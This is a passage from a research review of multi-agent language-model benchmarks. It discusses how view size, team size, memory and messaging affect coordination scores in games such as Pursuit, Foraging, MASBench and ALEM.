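| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with views of 3x3, 5x5 and 7x7 and teams of 8, 12 and 16 agents. Because the obstacle in Transport had been too hard to move, they replaced it with a solid square. Widening the view from 3x3 to 5x5 improved scores in Pursuit, Synchronization, Foraging and Flocking. Widening it further to 7x7 added little, and it slightly lowered the score in Transport.

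The effect of team size varied more. In Transport, 16 agents did better than eight because more of them could push. In Foraging, scores fell as the team grew, probably because agents blocked one another near the food and the nest. Pursuit worked best with 12 agents, while Synchronization showed the opposite pattern. Team size hardly affected Flocking.

#### Reading the two effects together

The written analysis covers view and team size separately and does not state whether all nine combinations were tested. Comparing eight agents that have a 7x7 view with 16 that have a 5x5 view would be a good test of the trade-off, because the two teams see nearly the same maximum number of cells in total (392 and 400). If the separate trends simply add up, the larger team should do better in Transport and the smaller one in Foraging.

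The comparison would favour the wider view if it held computation equal. Widening the view from 5x5 to 7x7 adds 24 cells to each view, or 120 map symbols to a prompt that contains five views. Increasing the team from eight agents to 16 doubles the number of calls to the model, from 800 to 1,600 over 100 rounds.

Some of the trends may be noise. In the main test, Gemini 2.0 Flash's Foraging scores had a standard deviation of 4.35 around an average of 5.8. With that much variation and five runs per setting, the average scores of two equally good settings would typically differ by about 2.8 points, nearly half the overall average.

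View size also determines which agents can communicate, because an agent receives messages only from agents within its view. It can receive messages from agents in the 8 surrounding cells with a 3x3 view, 24 with a 5x5 view and 48 with a 7x7 view. The gain from 3x3 to 5x5 could therefore come from seeing more, receiving more messages, or both.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that the 7x7 view helped little because a longer prompt makes the important details harder to pick out. This resembles the sight-range dilemma, but the cause must be different, since these agents did not learn on the task and so extra inputs could not have slowed their learning. The extra messages might also have distracted the agents. In a separate analysis, messages often predicted an agent's next action better than its view did, but their content was only weakly related to success.

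Some failures had more to do with memory than with range. For example, agents that had been away from the nest for a while seemed to forget where it was, possibly because the prompt contains only the last five views. If an agent walks straight away from the nest, one more cell of range keeps the nest in the prompt for only one more round. Including more views or a written note of the nest's position in the prompt would help for much longer.

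Gemini 2.0 Flash is also several generations old. If its difficulty was picking out details from a longer prompt, a current model might gain more from a 7x7 view.

### Newer benchmarks for language models

*MASBench* and *ALEM*, both from 2026, tested newer models, but neither isolates the effect of a wider view. *MASBench*, by Chu, Yu and colleagues, includes a game in which four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone and carry them to warehouses. Its smaller example map is 15x15 cells, with four agents and a 4x4 view, and its larger one is 18x18, with five agents and a 5x5 view. The larger maps also contain more resources. In its best configuration, Qwen-Plus scored 59.3 on the smaller maps and 64.9 on the larger ones, but map size, resources, view and team size all changed together, so the increase can't be credited to either the view or the extra agents.

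Chu and colleagues did isolate how agents use what they see. The scores below are percentages of what a planning program achieved with the whole map in view. Views and team sizes are the same in every column.

| Model | No memory or messages | Memory | Memory, messages to a random teammate | Memory, agent chooses whether and whom to message | The same, with structured messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
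| GPT-5-nano | 42.6 | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.9 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 38.7 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 |

Memory raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by more than 31 points without any new sensors or agents. Letting agents choose whom to message helped every model more than sending messages to random teammates.

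In one game, a message made up for an agent's narrow view. The agent was carrying four units of sand, but the only warehouse it could see had no room for sand. A teammate saw a warehouse with space, 12 columns from the agent, and told it the location. The agent delivered the sand there, raising the team's score from 8 to 12. To see that warehouse without the message, it would have needed a 25x25 view, larger than any map in the game.

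Information from a teammate can also be worse than a direct view. In another game, an agent standing on a warehouse could see that there was no room left for sand. It trusted earlier messages about free space over its own observation and tried to unload, but the delivery failed.

ALEM is a survival game in which teams of three gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) compared a lone agent with a team in the same world, with both using Gemma 4 31B. The lone agent earned 12.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks, and the team earned 11.4% when nothing in the game required cooperation. The team gets credit for a task if any member completes it, so two more agents should have made a higher score easier to reach. They brought no measurable gain, though the confidence intervals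 overlap, so the result does not show that they lowered the score.

The more revealing experiments varied what agents knew while keeping how far they could see fixed. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the reward for coordinated tasks when agents could send messages and 5.3% when they could not. For Gemma, the figures were 8.8% and 3.8%.

Tessera and colleagues also tested Gemma without the rules for joint actions or the hints about visible objects, such as how many agents must act on a tree at once. Agents could still exchange messages, but their coordination score was only 0.7%. With the rules and hints, it was 8.8%, although their score on ordinary tasks fell from 10.1% to 7.3%. A longer sensing range might have brought more trees into view, but without the hints the agents would still not have known which ones needed a teammate.
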